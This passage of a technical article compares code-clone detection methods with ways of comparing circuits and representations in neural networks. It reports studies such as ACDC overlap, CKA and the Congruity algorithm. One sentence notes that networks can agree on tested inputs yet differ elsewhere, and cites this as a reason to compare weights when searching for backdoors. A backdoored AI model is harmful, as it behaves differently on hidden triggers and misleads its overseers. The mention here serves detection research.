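| Edge | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | data | C uses `rate` |
| B → C | data | C uses `total` |
| C → D | data | D tests `tax` |
| C → E | data | E prints `tax` |
| D → E | control | D decides whether E runs |

No edge joins A and B, so a programmer can safely swap them. A token-based detector that uses placeholders converts the first two lines to `id = num` and `id = id(id)`, so the swap changes the sequence and breaks the match, but the graph stays the same. The graph also shows which swaps are unsafe. For example, C can't go above B because C uses the total that B calculates. If the programmer inserts a statement that does a separate job, such as counting the prices, the new graph still contains the old one.

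Svajlenko and Roy list reordering among the ways to produce a Type-4 clone, so comparing PDGs can find some Type-4 clones. It doesn't help much when the two pieces of code use different algorithms. For example, the addition in the loop version of `total` has an edge to itself, because each addition uses the result of the one before, but the version that calls itself has no such edge.

### Following two graphs in step

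The *backward slice* of a statement contains everything that can affect it. A program finds the slice by following the edges of the PDG in reverse from that statement. *Using Slicing to Identify Duplication in Source Code* (Komondoor and Horwitz, 2001) describes a clone detector that takes two backward slices at once, starting from two statements that have the same form apart from names and literal values. At each step back, the detector adds a statement to one slice only if it can add a matching statement to the other.

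One of their examples comes from bison, a Unix tool that generates parsers. Two of its loops enlarge a buffer (a block of memory) if it is full, store the current character in it and read the next one. Between these steps, the first loop also changes hyphens to underscores, and the second updates a number.

The detector starts from the two statements that store a character. It steps back to the statements that enlarge the buffer and the ones that read the next character, and adds them because they match. It then steps back again to the two tests for a full buffer, which also match. It leaves out the hyphen line, which has no match in the other copy, and the two loops, which have different conditions. The result is two clones of four statements each, even though a different extra line interrupts each copy.

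Backward slices can miss statements that belong together but don't affect each other. An error handler might print a message, record the error and free some memory, and none of these steps depends on the others. So the detector also takes one step forward from each pair of matching loops or conditions, to the statements they control.

Komondoor and Horwitz searched one file of bison by hand and found four groups of clones worth turning into procedures. Their tool found versions of all four, but it reported 43 groups, of which 19 were variants of those four and 24 were of no interest. Across this file and a second sample from bison, they identified 37 worthwhile clones in 11 groups. Ten of the clones had gaps, and two of the groups contained reordered statements. The tool took more than an hour and a half to process bison's 11,540 lines. They attributed the slowness mainly to their unoptimised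 code.

Jens Krinke's *Identifying Similar Code with Program Dependence Graphs*, also from 2001, uses a looser test. His method starts from a pair of matching nodes, follows edges of the same kind through both graphs, and keeps the parts it reaches by matching paths. It limits the length of these paths to keep the search manageable. The two subgraphs need not correspond node for node, so one statement in the first program can match several in the second.

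### The cost of matching graphs

Finding an exact copy of one graph inside another is called *subgraph isomorphism*. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The nodes of a 10-node graph can be assigned to distinct nodes of a 20-node graph in about 670 billion ways (20 × 19 × … × 11).

Programs are easier to match than this suggests, because an assignment can match only another assignment and a `return` only another `return`. Suppose the larger graph has five nodes of each of four types, and the smaller one has three, three, two and two. Then only 1.4 million of the 670 billion possibilities pair every node with one of the same type, and a search can abandon most of those as soon as an edge fails to match.

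*GPLAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) uses this to detect plagiarism. It reports a procedure as copied if at least 90 percent of its graph appears in the graph of a suspect procedure. The types are broad, so statement C above would match `tax = rate + total`; both are assignments.

GPLAG uses two filters to avoid most of the graph comparisons. The first discards very small procedures, and pairs in which the suspect is too small to contain 90 percent of the original. The second counts the nodes of each type in both graphs and discards the pair if the counts differ too much under a statistical test. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the filters by comparing three programs with exact copies of themselves.

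| Program | Pairs compared without filters | Time | Matches | Pairs compared with both filters | Time | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bc | 3,136 | 251 s | 63 | 293 | 0.06 s | 60 |
| less | 11,449 | 1,171 s | 125 | 1,288 | 7.4 s | 114 |
| tar | 6,889 | 853 s | 110 | 722 | 123 s | 89 |

The first filter alone removed almost half of the pairs but saved hardly any time, so a few difficult pairs must take most of the time. The second filter lost some matches, but probably not important ones. In bc, the comparison covered 56 procedures. Each procedure has the same counts as its own copy and should pass the filter, so the three lost matches were probably between different procedures.

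Searching for every repeated subgraph is much harder than checking pairs of procedures. *Rethinking Dependence Clones* describes a Java program of 70,000 lines in which more than 700 million subgraphs occurred at least five times. There were so many because every piece of a repeated subgraph also repeats. No developer could read such a list, so the researchers developed a way to select representative examples.

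*Scalable Detection of Semantic Clones* (Gabel, Jiang and Su, 2008) avoids graph matching by comparing trees instead. Its method uses the PDG to pick out groups of statements that are likely to form one computation, even if other code separates them. It then compares the syntax trees of those statements as Deckard does, by counting the nodes of each kind and grouping similar counts. This made it possible to search programs with millions of lines, including the Linux kernel. But the method uses the PDG's edges only to choose the statements, so two groups with the same kinds of statements can match even if data flows differently within them.

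### Circuits and dependence graphs

A circuit resembles a program dependence graph because it is also a directed graph of which parts feed into which. This is only an analogy, and it is weakest in how the edges are determined.

The code determines the edges of a PDG. Statement C uses `rate`, so the edge A → C exists whatever prices the program receives. A transformer's design also determines a graph, but that graph connects nearly every part to every later part and is identical for all networks of the same design. These networks differ in how much each connection matters for a task. Researchers estimate this by patching activations on chosen inputs, then delete the edges that fall below a threshold. In this respect, a circuit is more like a *dynamic slice*, which contains only the statements that affected a result in a particular run.

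The choice of method can greatly change the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving ACDC's threshold up or down by one step changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. They also tried EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The two methods often chose different edges even with the same model, inputs and number of edges, partly because EAP-IG worked badly at that circuit size. In the larger models, its circuits recovered 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 percent for ACDC's.

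Circuits also have fewer types of node than programs do. A program statement can be an assignment, a call, a condition or a `return`, but nearly all of a circuit's nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. This would make it hard to match the circuits of unrelated networks as graphs. Most researchers instead compare circuits from a single model, or from a base model and its fine-tune, where the seventh head of layer 3 is the same part in both circuits. For models of different sizes, they first work out what each head does and then compare those roles.

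### Scoring the overlap between circuits

The usual score is the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of edges,

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose two circuits each connect the heads *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to the output.

| Circuit | Edges |
|---|---|
| 1 | *a* → *c*, *b* → *c*, *c* → output, *a* → *d*, *d* → output |
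| 2 | *a* → *c*, *c* → *d*, *c* → output, *b* → *d*, *d* → output |

The two circuits share three edges (*a* → *c*, *c* → output and *d* → output) out of seven distinct edges in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Comparing only the nodes gives an overlap of 1, because both circuits use the same nodes.

An overlap score needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If two circuits each contained a random 4.4 percent of a model's edges, their overlap would be about 0.02, so 0.43 would be high for circuits of that size. A difference in size also limits the score, so a circuit of four edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of ten has an overlap of only 0.4.

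Because the Jaccard index doesn't measure what the edges do, some researchers add a *transfer test*. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes one for comparing tasks A and B. The researcher runs the model on task A, keeps the normal signals on the edges of B's circuit, and replaces the signals on all other edges with ones from a corrupted prompt. If the model can still do task A, then B's circuit is enough for both tasks. Testing every pair of tasks this way takes about 20 GPU hours for one model.

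### The John-and-Mary circuit in other models

Researchers have compared circuits across models most often for indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task. Sun and Toneva summarise two studies from 2024. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium use the same circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes use a consistent circuit that differs from GPT-2's. Larger models needed more components to carry out the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues also followed the circuit through training on 300 billion tokens and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the attention heads that carried it out changed.

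To test these conclusions another way, Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering only parts outside its known circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then checked whether a model's activations were closer to its own variants' activations or to another model's. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 if the other model is just as close as the variants, and 0 if the variants are always closer. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

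This agrees with the earlier studies but is not independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to make the variants. GPT-2 and Pythia also had different training data, which could make their activations differ even if they shared a mechanism. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the 2024 studies compared whole heads, not individual edges. Merullo's team also searched for each circuit only once, so their results can't show how much a circuit would change if someone repeated the search on the same model.

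### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this variation using the copying task, in which a model must continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They changed only how common the words were. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, with 703 words of similar length in each. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

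For each condition, they generated three separate sets of examples and ran ACDC on each. With five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits. Every model except the smallest got at least 93 percent of the examples right in every band.

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. The last column of the table shows the result of a test described below.

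| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The differences between bands are statistically reliable but far smaller than the differences between repeated searches. In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

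To find out whether the bands used different mechanisms, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. If the edges specific to rare words did something special for those words, they should have helped mainly with them, but they helped with every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

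The band-specific edges were also unstable. Only about 1 percent of them appeared in all three searches for their band, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the edges common to all conditions. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14 to 71 percent.

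Redundancy can explain how the same mechanism produces different circuits. Suppose either head *a* or head *b* is enough to carry a signal. If cutting *a* has an effect just below ACDC's threshold, ACDC deletes *a*. The signal then depends on *b*, so ACDC keeps *b*. With slightly different examples, the effect of cutting *a* might be just above the threshold, so ACDC would keep *a* and could delete *b*. The two runs would then give different circuits for the same model. Consistent with this, exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many valid circuits for a single network.

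The team also exchanged activations between examples from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activation at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two examples came from the same band. One difference between the bands was that the models reached their answer in later layers when the words were rare, and the researchers don't know why.

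### Keeping too many edges

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose head *a* sends signals to *c*, *d* and *e*, but the circuit includes only *a* → *c*. *Edge-level* scoring keeps that one signal and corrupts the other two. *Source-level* scoring keeps all three, because *a* belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies use the source-level method or something similar.

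Source-level scoring makes incomplete circuits look much better than they are. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions reached an accuracy of about 12 percent with edge-level scoring. Source-level scoring raised this by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70M. A researcher who used only source-level scoring could conclude that a small core explains the behaviour, even though the model relies on many connections outside it.

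### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. The researchers therefore built a case in which they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first text token determined which of two rules the model had to follow. One rule was to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer.

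Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, while disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged memory but not copying. In the team's usual tests on these six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.14 expected from their size alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

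This shows that the tests can detect two clearly separate mechanisms in a small network, but they might not detect two that partly overlap in a large one. For the copying task in Pythia, the tests had an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a small advantage for band-specific edges, which helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. They attribute this to their patching method, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced signals with zeros instead of signals from corrupted prompts. That is reasonable evidence for Pythia-160M, where the edges still raised accuracy by about 13 points on every band. The evidence is much weaker for the three largest models, because zeros damaged them so badly that the edges hardly helped on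 any band.

ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the text at once, so the study could not rule out differences between positions, or between features inside one head. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits with different edges again transferred well, keeping 94 to 99 percent of the benefit. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that experiment, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

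The study compared circuits within one model, which gives a baseline for comparing different models. If two searches of the same model can find circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, a similar score between a base model and its fine-tune is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the mechanism. To show a structural change, a researcher would need to repeat the search on both models and find that the overlap between them is clearly lower than the overlap within each. Even then, fine-tuning could have changed the edges without changing the algorithm.

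### What high overlap shows

High overlap can be misleading too, because some parts of a model contribute to almost everything it does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in several models, counting components instead of edges. In the Gemma-2 models, any two tasks had an overlap of at least 0.62 under EAP-IG. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification contained exactly the same components, though a model presumably doesn't work out "true and false" in the same way as it chooses between John and Mary. In most cases, removing the components for one task damaged other tasks about as much as that task.

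Comparing edges is stricter but doesn't solve the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task and found average overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66. In a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to keep track of which things belong together, the circuits for two versions had an overlap of 0.46 but were not interchangeable. On one version, its own circuit scored 93 percent for how well it reproduced the model's behaviour, while the other version's circuit scored 39 percent. In another study, of Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had a lower overlap, 0.37, but transferred much better. The two studies selected edges differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that no single overlap score can separate shared mechanisms from different ones.

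Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, describes overlap between tasks as established evidence of shared computation. In one model, it compared circuits from two halves of the data for a single grading task. The circuits from the two halves overlapped at least as much as circuits for different grading tasks, so the overlap between tasks is not an effect of small samples. But this control can't show whether the shared parts are specific to grading or are used for most tasks. That would require a comparison with circuits for an unrelated task.

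Two circuits with identical diagrams could compute different things. In the tax program, changing `rate * total` to `rate + total` leaves all five edges in place. A programmer can see the change by reading statement C, but a circuit diagram shows only that one head feeds another, not what signal the first head sends or what the second does with it.

A transfer test between models can provide better evidence when the models have corresponding parts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses one to study anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's answer towards it. The study measures how many important edges a base model shares with its instruction-tuned version, then tests the circuit from one model in the other, because overlap alone does not show that the edges do the same job. With networks trained from different seeds, a researcher would have to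 pair the heads first, and a failed transfer could mean either that the mechanisms differ or that the pairing was wrong.

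## Comparing behaviour through outputs and internal states

Two programs can have identical dependence graphs and still compute different things, so some researchers compare what programs do when they run. They can compare only the outputs, or internal values as well. Both approaches have counterparts for neural networks, though this is an analogy and not a published result.

### Running code on random inputs

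*Automatic mining of functionally equivalent code fragments via random testing* (Jiang and Su, 2009) presents EQMiner, a tool that looks for semantic clones by running code. It cuts a program into fragments, runs them on the same random inputs and groups those whose outputs agree. *Scalable Detection of Similar Code* (Jiang, 2009) describes the steps in detail.

1. Cut each procedure into runs of consecutive statements. A procedure with *n* statements has up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them, so the five-statement tax program has up to 15. EQMiner skips fragments with fewer than ten statements.
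2. Identify each fragment's inputs and outputs. An input is a variable that the fragment uses before setting it. An output is a value that it returns, or a variable that it sets and then doesn't use. In `tax = rate * total`, the inputs are `rate` and `total` and the output is `tax`.
3. Run every fragment on ten random inputs made of whole numbers from −127 to 128. Programmers may arrange the same variables differently, so EQMiner tries up to 120 orderings of each input.
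4. Group the fragments whose outputs agree on all ten inputs, whatever order the outputs come in. If a fragment crashes or runs for more than half a second, its error code counts as its output.

Jiang first tried EQMiner on a program with seven sorting procedures. It put bubble sort, selection sort and the non-recursive versions of quicksort and mergesort in one group. It left out heapsort because it treated an internal flag as an output. It also left out the two recursive sorts because it replaces the result of every procedure call with a random number. For the same reason, it could match a fragment that calls `sum(prices)` with one that calls `max(prices)`.

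Jiang then ran EQMiner on 830,319 fragments of the Linux kernel, which took 189 hours on a computer cluster. Just under 58 percent of the fragments in its groups did not appear in any group found by Deckard, the tree-based detector, so many of the matches were probably not copies. After EQMiner removed overlapping fragments, 32,996 groups remained, covering about 624,000 lines of code. The largest group contained 3,842 fragments, which typically did some work and then set the output to an unknown value, such as the result of a call. Because EQMiner had replaced that value with a random input, all these fragments seemed to just return their input. Jiang doubts that calling them equivalent is useful.

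To estimate the false positives, Jiang ran the 1,913 fragments in 128 groups on 100 new inputs. At least once, 28 percent of the fragments gave a different output from the fragment representing their group. But when EQMiner regrouped the fragments using the new inputs, only 3 percent matched no other fragment. This suggests that many of the faulty groups combined fragments that computed two or more different functions. Another 100 inputs raised the two figures to 32 and 3.5 percent.

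Testing on more inputs can't correct every mistake EQMiner makes. Jiang's definition of equivalence requires one ordering of the variables that works for all inputs, but EQMiner lets the ordering change from one input to the next. A fragment that computes *x* − *y* therefore matches one that computes |*x* − *y*|. On the inputs 3 and 5, the first fragment gives −2 or 2 depending on the order, and the second always gives 2. This counts as a match because EQMiner requires only one output in common.

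The approach may also be hard to apply to other languages. *Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments* (2018) reports that a similar method had several limitations when applied to a varied set of Java systems.

### Why agreement can be accidental

The idea for EQMiner came from a random test of whether two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable can have the same value at no more than ten points. If a tester picks one of a million values at random, the chance that the polynomials agree there is at most 1 in 100,000, so a single test is nearly conclusive.

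Ordinary code has no such guarantee, because a condition can make two fragments differ on only one input. In one of Jiang's examples, two fragments are identical except that one tests `input < 23456` and the other `input < 23457`. They behave differently only when the input is 23456. EQMiner would miss this difference because it never tries a number above 128. It would also miss the FreeType flaw, because no number in its range is large enough to make the sum wrap round.

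If two fragments differ on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that they agree on all of *m* random tests is

(1 − *p*)^*m*.

If a difference affects one input in a hundred, ten tests will miss it 90 percent of the time, and a tester needs 299 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Even these figures assume the tester draws from the full range of inputs.

Two programs can give the same output on every possible input and still use different algorithms. EQMiner correctly grouped bubble sort with mergesort, because they compute the same function. On the seven-number lists in Jiang's test, bubble sort needs at most 21 comparisons and mergesort at most 14. On a list of a million numbers, bubble sort can need about 500 billion and mergesort about 19 million. Jiang notes that EQMiner ignores a program's intermediate states and so may not be directly suitable for detecting plagiarism.

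### Comparing what programs leave in memory

A detector can cover many inputs at once if it treats them as symbols, as in algebra. *MeCC* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2011) does this for C programs. It analyses each procedure without running the code and records what every memory location could contain at the end, and under which conditions. This record is called an *abstract memory state*.

One of their examples compares two procedures that take a list and a number *b*. The first checks whether the list's length is greater than 5, and if so calls another procedure, which reserves some memory if *b* is positive. The second checks both conditions itself. MeCC records these possibilities for the value they return:

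| Returned value | Condition in the first procedure | Condition in the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Address of new memory | length > 5 and *b* > 0 | length > 5 and *b* > 0 |
| 0 | length ≤ 5, or both length > 5 and *b* ≤ 0 | length ≤ 5 or *b* ≤ 0 |

The conditions for returning 0 look different, but MeCC simplifies them and finds them equivalent. It also ignores variable names, so it recognises the procedures as clones. Detectors based on program dependence graphs can miss such pairs because one version does part of its work in a separate procedure.

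When two states match only partly, MeCC pairs up their locations and calculates

2 × (total similarity of the pairs) / (number of locations in both states).

If one state has three locations, the other has four, and the best pairs score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 2 × 2.1 / 7 = 0.6. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty for small procedures, then checked the reported clones by hand.

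| Program searched | Clones reported | False positives | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 264 | 39 (15%) | 82 | 13 |
| Apache | 191 | 24 (13%) | 71 | 10 |
| PostgreSQL | 278 | 47 (17%) | 88 | 14 |

MeCC's most common false positives were procedures that set up data structures. Of the 37 Type-4 clones MeCC found, Deckard and the dependence-graph method of Gabel, Jiang and Su each found two, and CCFinder found none. This comparison leaves out any clones MeCC missed. On a separate set of 16 known clones, MeCC found 15.

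Procedures with similar memory states can still behave differently. In an Apache pair that Kim and colleagues classify as Type 4, both procedures store a copy of a configuration setting, but only one converts it to lower case. In a PostgreSQL pair, both procedures look up a value by name, but only one checks that it has received a name. The other has an exploitable bug, one of 55 that the team found among the Type-3 and Type-4 clones. The difference between such clones is often more useful to a maintainer than the similarity.

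Loops are MeCC's main weakness. If a value is still changing after five rounds of analysis, MeCC marks it as unknown, and it never counts two unknown values as equal. In a C version of `total`, the sum would become unknown and would not match the sum even in an exact copy. So although MeCC considers more inputs than EQMiner, it would have difficulty matching the sorting procedures that EQMiner grouped correctly.

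### How often two networks agree

The network equivalent of EQMiner's test is to give two networks the same inputs and count how often their top answers match. This count is less informative when both networks are accurate, because two models that are each right 99.9 percent of the time must agree on at least 99.8 percent of the test inputs. Liao and Liang's models therefore agreed almost perfectly on ordinary documents, despite their differences.

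One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Shared errors are better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers, because training pushes every model towards the correct answers. But two models can make the same errors because they learned from the same flawed data.

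A researcher can compare probabilities as well as top answers. Suppose one model gives "Mary" a probability of 99 percent and "John" 1 percent, while another gives them 51 and 49 percent. Their top answers agree, but a small change to the prompt could reverse the second model's answer. A standard measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. It is 0 if the models give identical probabilities, and about 0.62 here.

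None of these measures can detect a difference that the test inputs don't trigger. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 unless its total input is positive, so it can act like a condition in a program. Two networks can therefore agree exactly on one range of inputs and differ on another. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give this as a reason to compare weights when looking for backdoors.

Even a handwritten algorithm can have such a gap. Sun and Toneva describe six methods for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. One sorts the list and tests whether the differences between neighbours are all equal. As they describe it, this method would wrongly accept a list of ten 5s, because every difference is 0. Only ten of the 10¹⁰ possible lists cause this error, so a random test would almost certainly miss it.

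### Comparing activations

Researchers can also compare networks' representations, meaning the activations they produce at some layer over a set of inputs. Networks trained from different random seeds have no common axes, but researchers can still check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. If "cat" and "cats" produce nearly the same activations in one network and very different ones in the other, the networks represent these words differently, whatever order their neurons are in.

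*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a widely used measure of this kind, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To calculate the simplest version, a researcher records each network's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, then subtracts each column's average from its entries. If *X* and *Y* are the resulting tables,

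CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number results from listing how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, then taking the cosine of the two lists. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

In a small example, network A has one neuron that indicates whether a word is plural and another that indicates whether it names an animal. Network B has only a neuron for plurals.

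| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 1) | 1 |
| cups | (1, −1) | 1 |
| cat | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| cup | (−1, −1) | −1 |

Every column already averages 0. Multiplying the tables gives *X*ᵀ*Y* = (4, 0), ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ is √32 and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ is 4, so CKA is 16 / (√32 × 4) = 0.71. A network C could have one neuron that adds A's two activations and another that subtracts the second from the first. Neither neuron would represent plurals or animals alone, but C's CKA with A would be exactly 1, because the relative distances between words are the same in both networks.

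### How CKA can mislead

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what matters for the task. If A's plural neuron took the values 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, removing the animal neuron would leave a CKA of 0.994 between the old and new activations. Yet if a later layer depends on whether the word names an animal, the removal could ruin the network's answers.

A single unusual input can also dominate the CKA score. Suppose two networks have one neuron each, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs. Their CKA is 0. If a fifth input gives both neurons an activation of 10, CKA rises to 0.91, although the activations on the first four inputs are still uncorrelated.

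The score also rises when there are many neurons and few inputs. Random activations in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so two unrelated networks can both represent all pairs of inputs as about equally different. For two networks with *p* independent random neurons each and *n* inputs, CKA is about *p*/(*n* + *p*), which is roughly 0.79 for 768 neurons and 200 inputs. Researchers can reduce the problem by using more inputs or a corrected version of the formula, and they can calculate a baseline by shuffling the inputs of one network.

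Recent work has not established CKA as a standard test of whether mechanisms match. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarks similarity measures on image, language and graph networks, found that none performed best across all three. In 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cited Kornblith and colleagues' work as an example of comparisons that may not hold beyond the inputs tested.

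Even a valid CKA of 1 wouldn't show that two networks compute their representations in the same way. In the last layer, a network that sorts a list and one that looks for duplicates might both represent only "yes" and "no". Their CKA there would be 1, although their algorithms differ. Comparing earlier layers may reveal the difference, but a researcher then has to decide how low a score must be to indicate a different algorithm.

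### Interpretive equivalence

Instead of using this fixed cutoff, Sun and Toneva ask whether two models differ more than models with the same mechanism do.

Sun and Toneva define an *interpretation* as an explanation of how a model performs a task, stated at a chosen level of detail. An *implementation* of an interpretation is any model that the interpretation correctly explains. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations because one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits.

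They measure how far apart two interpretations are by the *Hausdorff distance* between their sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest implementation in the other set. It is small only if every implementation of each interpretation has a close counterpart among the other's implementations.

Researchers have to fix the level of detail in advance. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise two models that compute the same function always have a common interpretation, because a researcher could choose a level that includes only the input and the output.

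In practice, nobody can list every implementation, so they use representations as a substitute. They prove that the distance *D* between two interpretations satisfies

(*d* − errors) / (*c* + 1) ≤ *D* ≤ *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *d* + errors.

Here *d* is the distance between the two models' representations, and *c* limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter its representation. *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary. The errors differ between the two sides, and they include any difference between the models' outputs and any mismatch between those outputs and the linearly transformed representations.

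The left side means that very different representations are evidence of different interpretations if *c* and the errors are small. The right side is less helpful because *D* could be as large as *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ even if two models have identical representations. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence of similar interpretations when an interpretation has many dissimilar implementations. The errors may also be large in early layers, where a language model's activations do not yet resemble its output.

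### The Congruity algorithm

Sun and Toneva estimate interpretive equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity. In Python, it looks roughly like this:

```python
def congruity(model_1, model_2, n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n):
        a, a2 = two_variants(model_1)
        b, b2 = two_variants(model_2)
        s = s + own_is_closer(a, a2, b)
        s = s + own_is_closer(b, b2, a)
    return 1 - abs(s / n - 1)

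def own_is_closer(x, own, other):
    if distance(x, own) <= distance(x, other):
        return 1
    return 0
```

The count `s` starts at 0. In each round, the algorithm takes two variants of each model, which should share that model's mechanism. The first call to `own_is_closer` adds 1 to `s` if variant `a` is at least as close to the other variant of model 1 as to a variant of model 2. The second call does the same for `b`, with the models swapped. After *n* rounds, `s` is between 0 and 2*n*.

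If the two models have the same implementations, and the variants are a fair sample of them, a variant of the same model should be closer about half the time, so `s` is about *n* and the score is about 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, `s` is 2*n* and the score is 0. If they are closer in 14 of the 20 comparisons over ten rounds, the score is 1 − |1.4 − 1| = 0.6.

To find the distance between two variants, the algorithm checks how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the activations from all layers, the distance is the larger of

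min over *A* of ‖*AH*₁ − *H*₂‖ and min over *B* of ‖*H*₁ − *BH*₂‖,

where *A* and *B* are linear transformations that never make a vector longer. The transformation removes irrelevant differences in the order or direction of the neurons' axes. Using both directions prevents a model from counting as close merely because its activations contain the other's along with much else.

The algorithm only compares two distances, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold for similar activations. But its formula adds the results from the two models before calculating the score, which can hide differences between them. Suppose the variants of model 1 all lie at the centre of a sphere of radius 1, while those of model 2 are scattered over its surface. In a space with many dimensions, two random points on the surface are about 1.4 apart, but each is only 1 from the centre. Every variant is then closer to the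 variants of model 1 than to those of model 2. The total is *n* and the score is a perfect 1, although the two groups are easy to tell apart. Reporting the result for each model separately would reveal the difference.

### Testing Congruity

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on their six hand-coded transformers. They trained 100 variants of each, starting from new random weights. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer. Training pushed each variant to respond to changes in its activations just as the hand-written algorithm would to the corresponding changes in its variables. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate.

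Variants of the same algorithm scored high against each other. The four sorting algorithms differ in what they do after sorting. For example, one checks that the gaps between neighbours are equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 against each other, but only 0.01 against the two algorithms that look for duplicates. Congruity scores therefore separated the two broad approaches almost perfectly and reflected the partial similarity among the sorting algorithms.

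The second test compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John-and-Mary task, where the average score was only 0.13 between the families but much higher within each. This time, Sun and Toneva made the variants without training new models. They replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence in which John and Mary had swapped places, then compared activations on 200 sentences.

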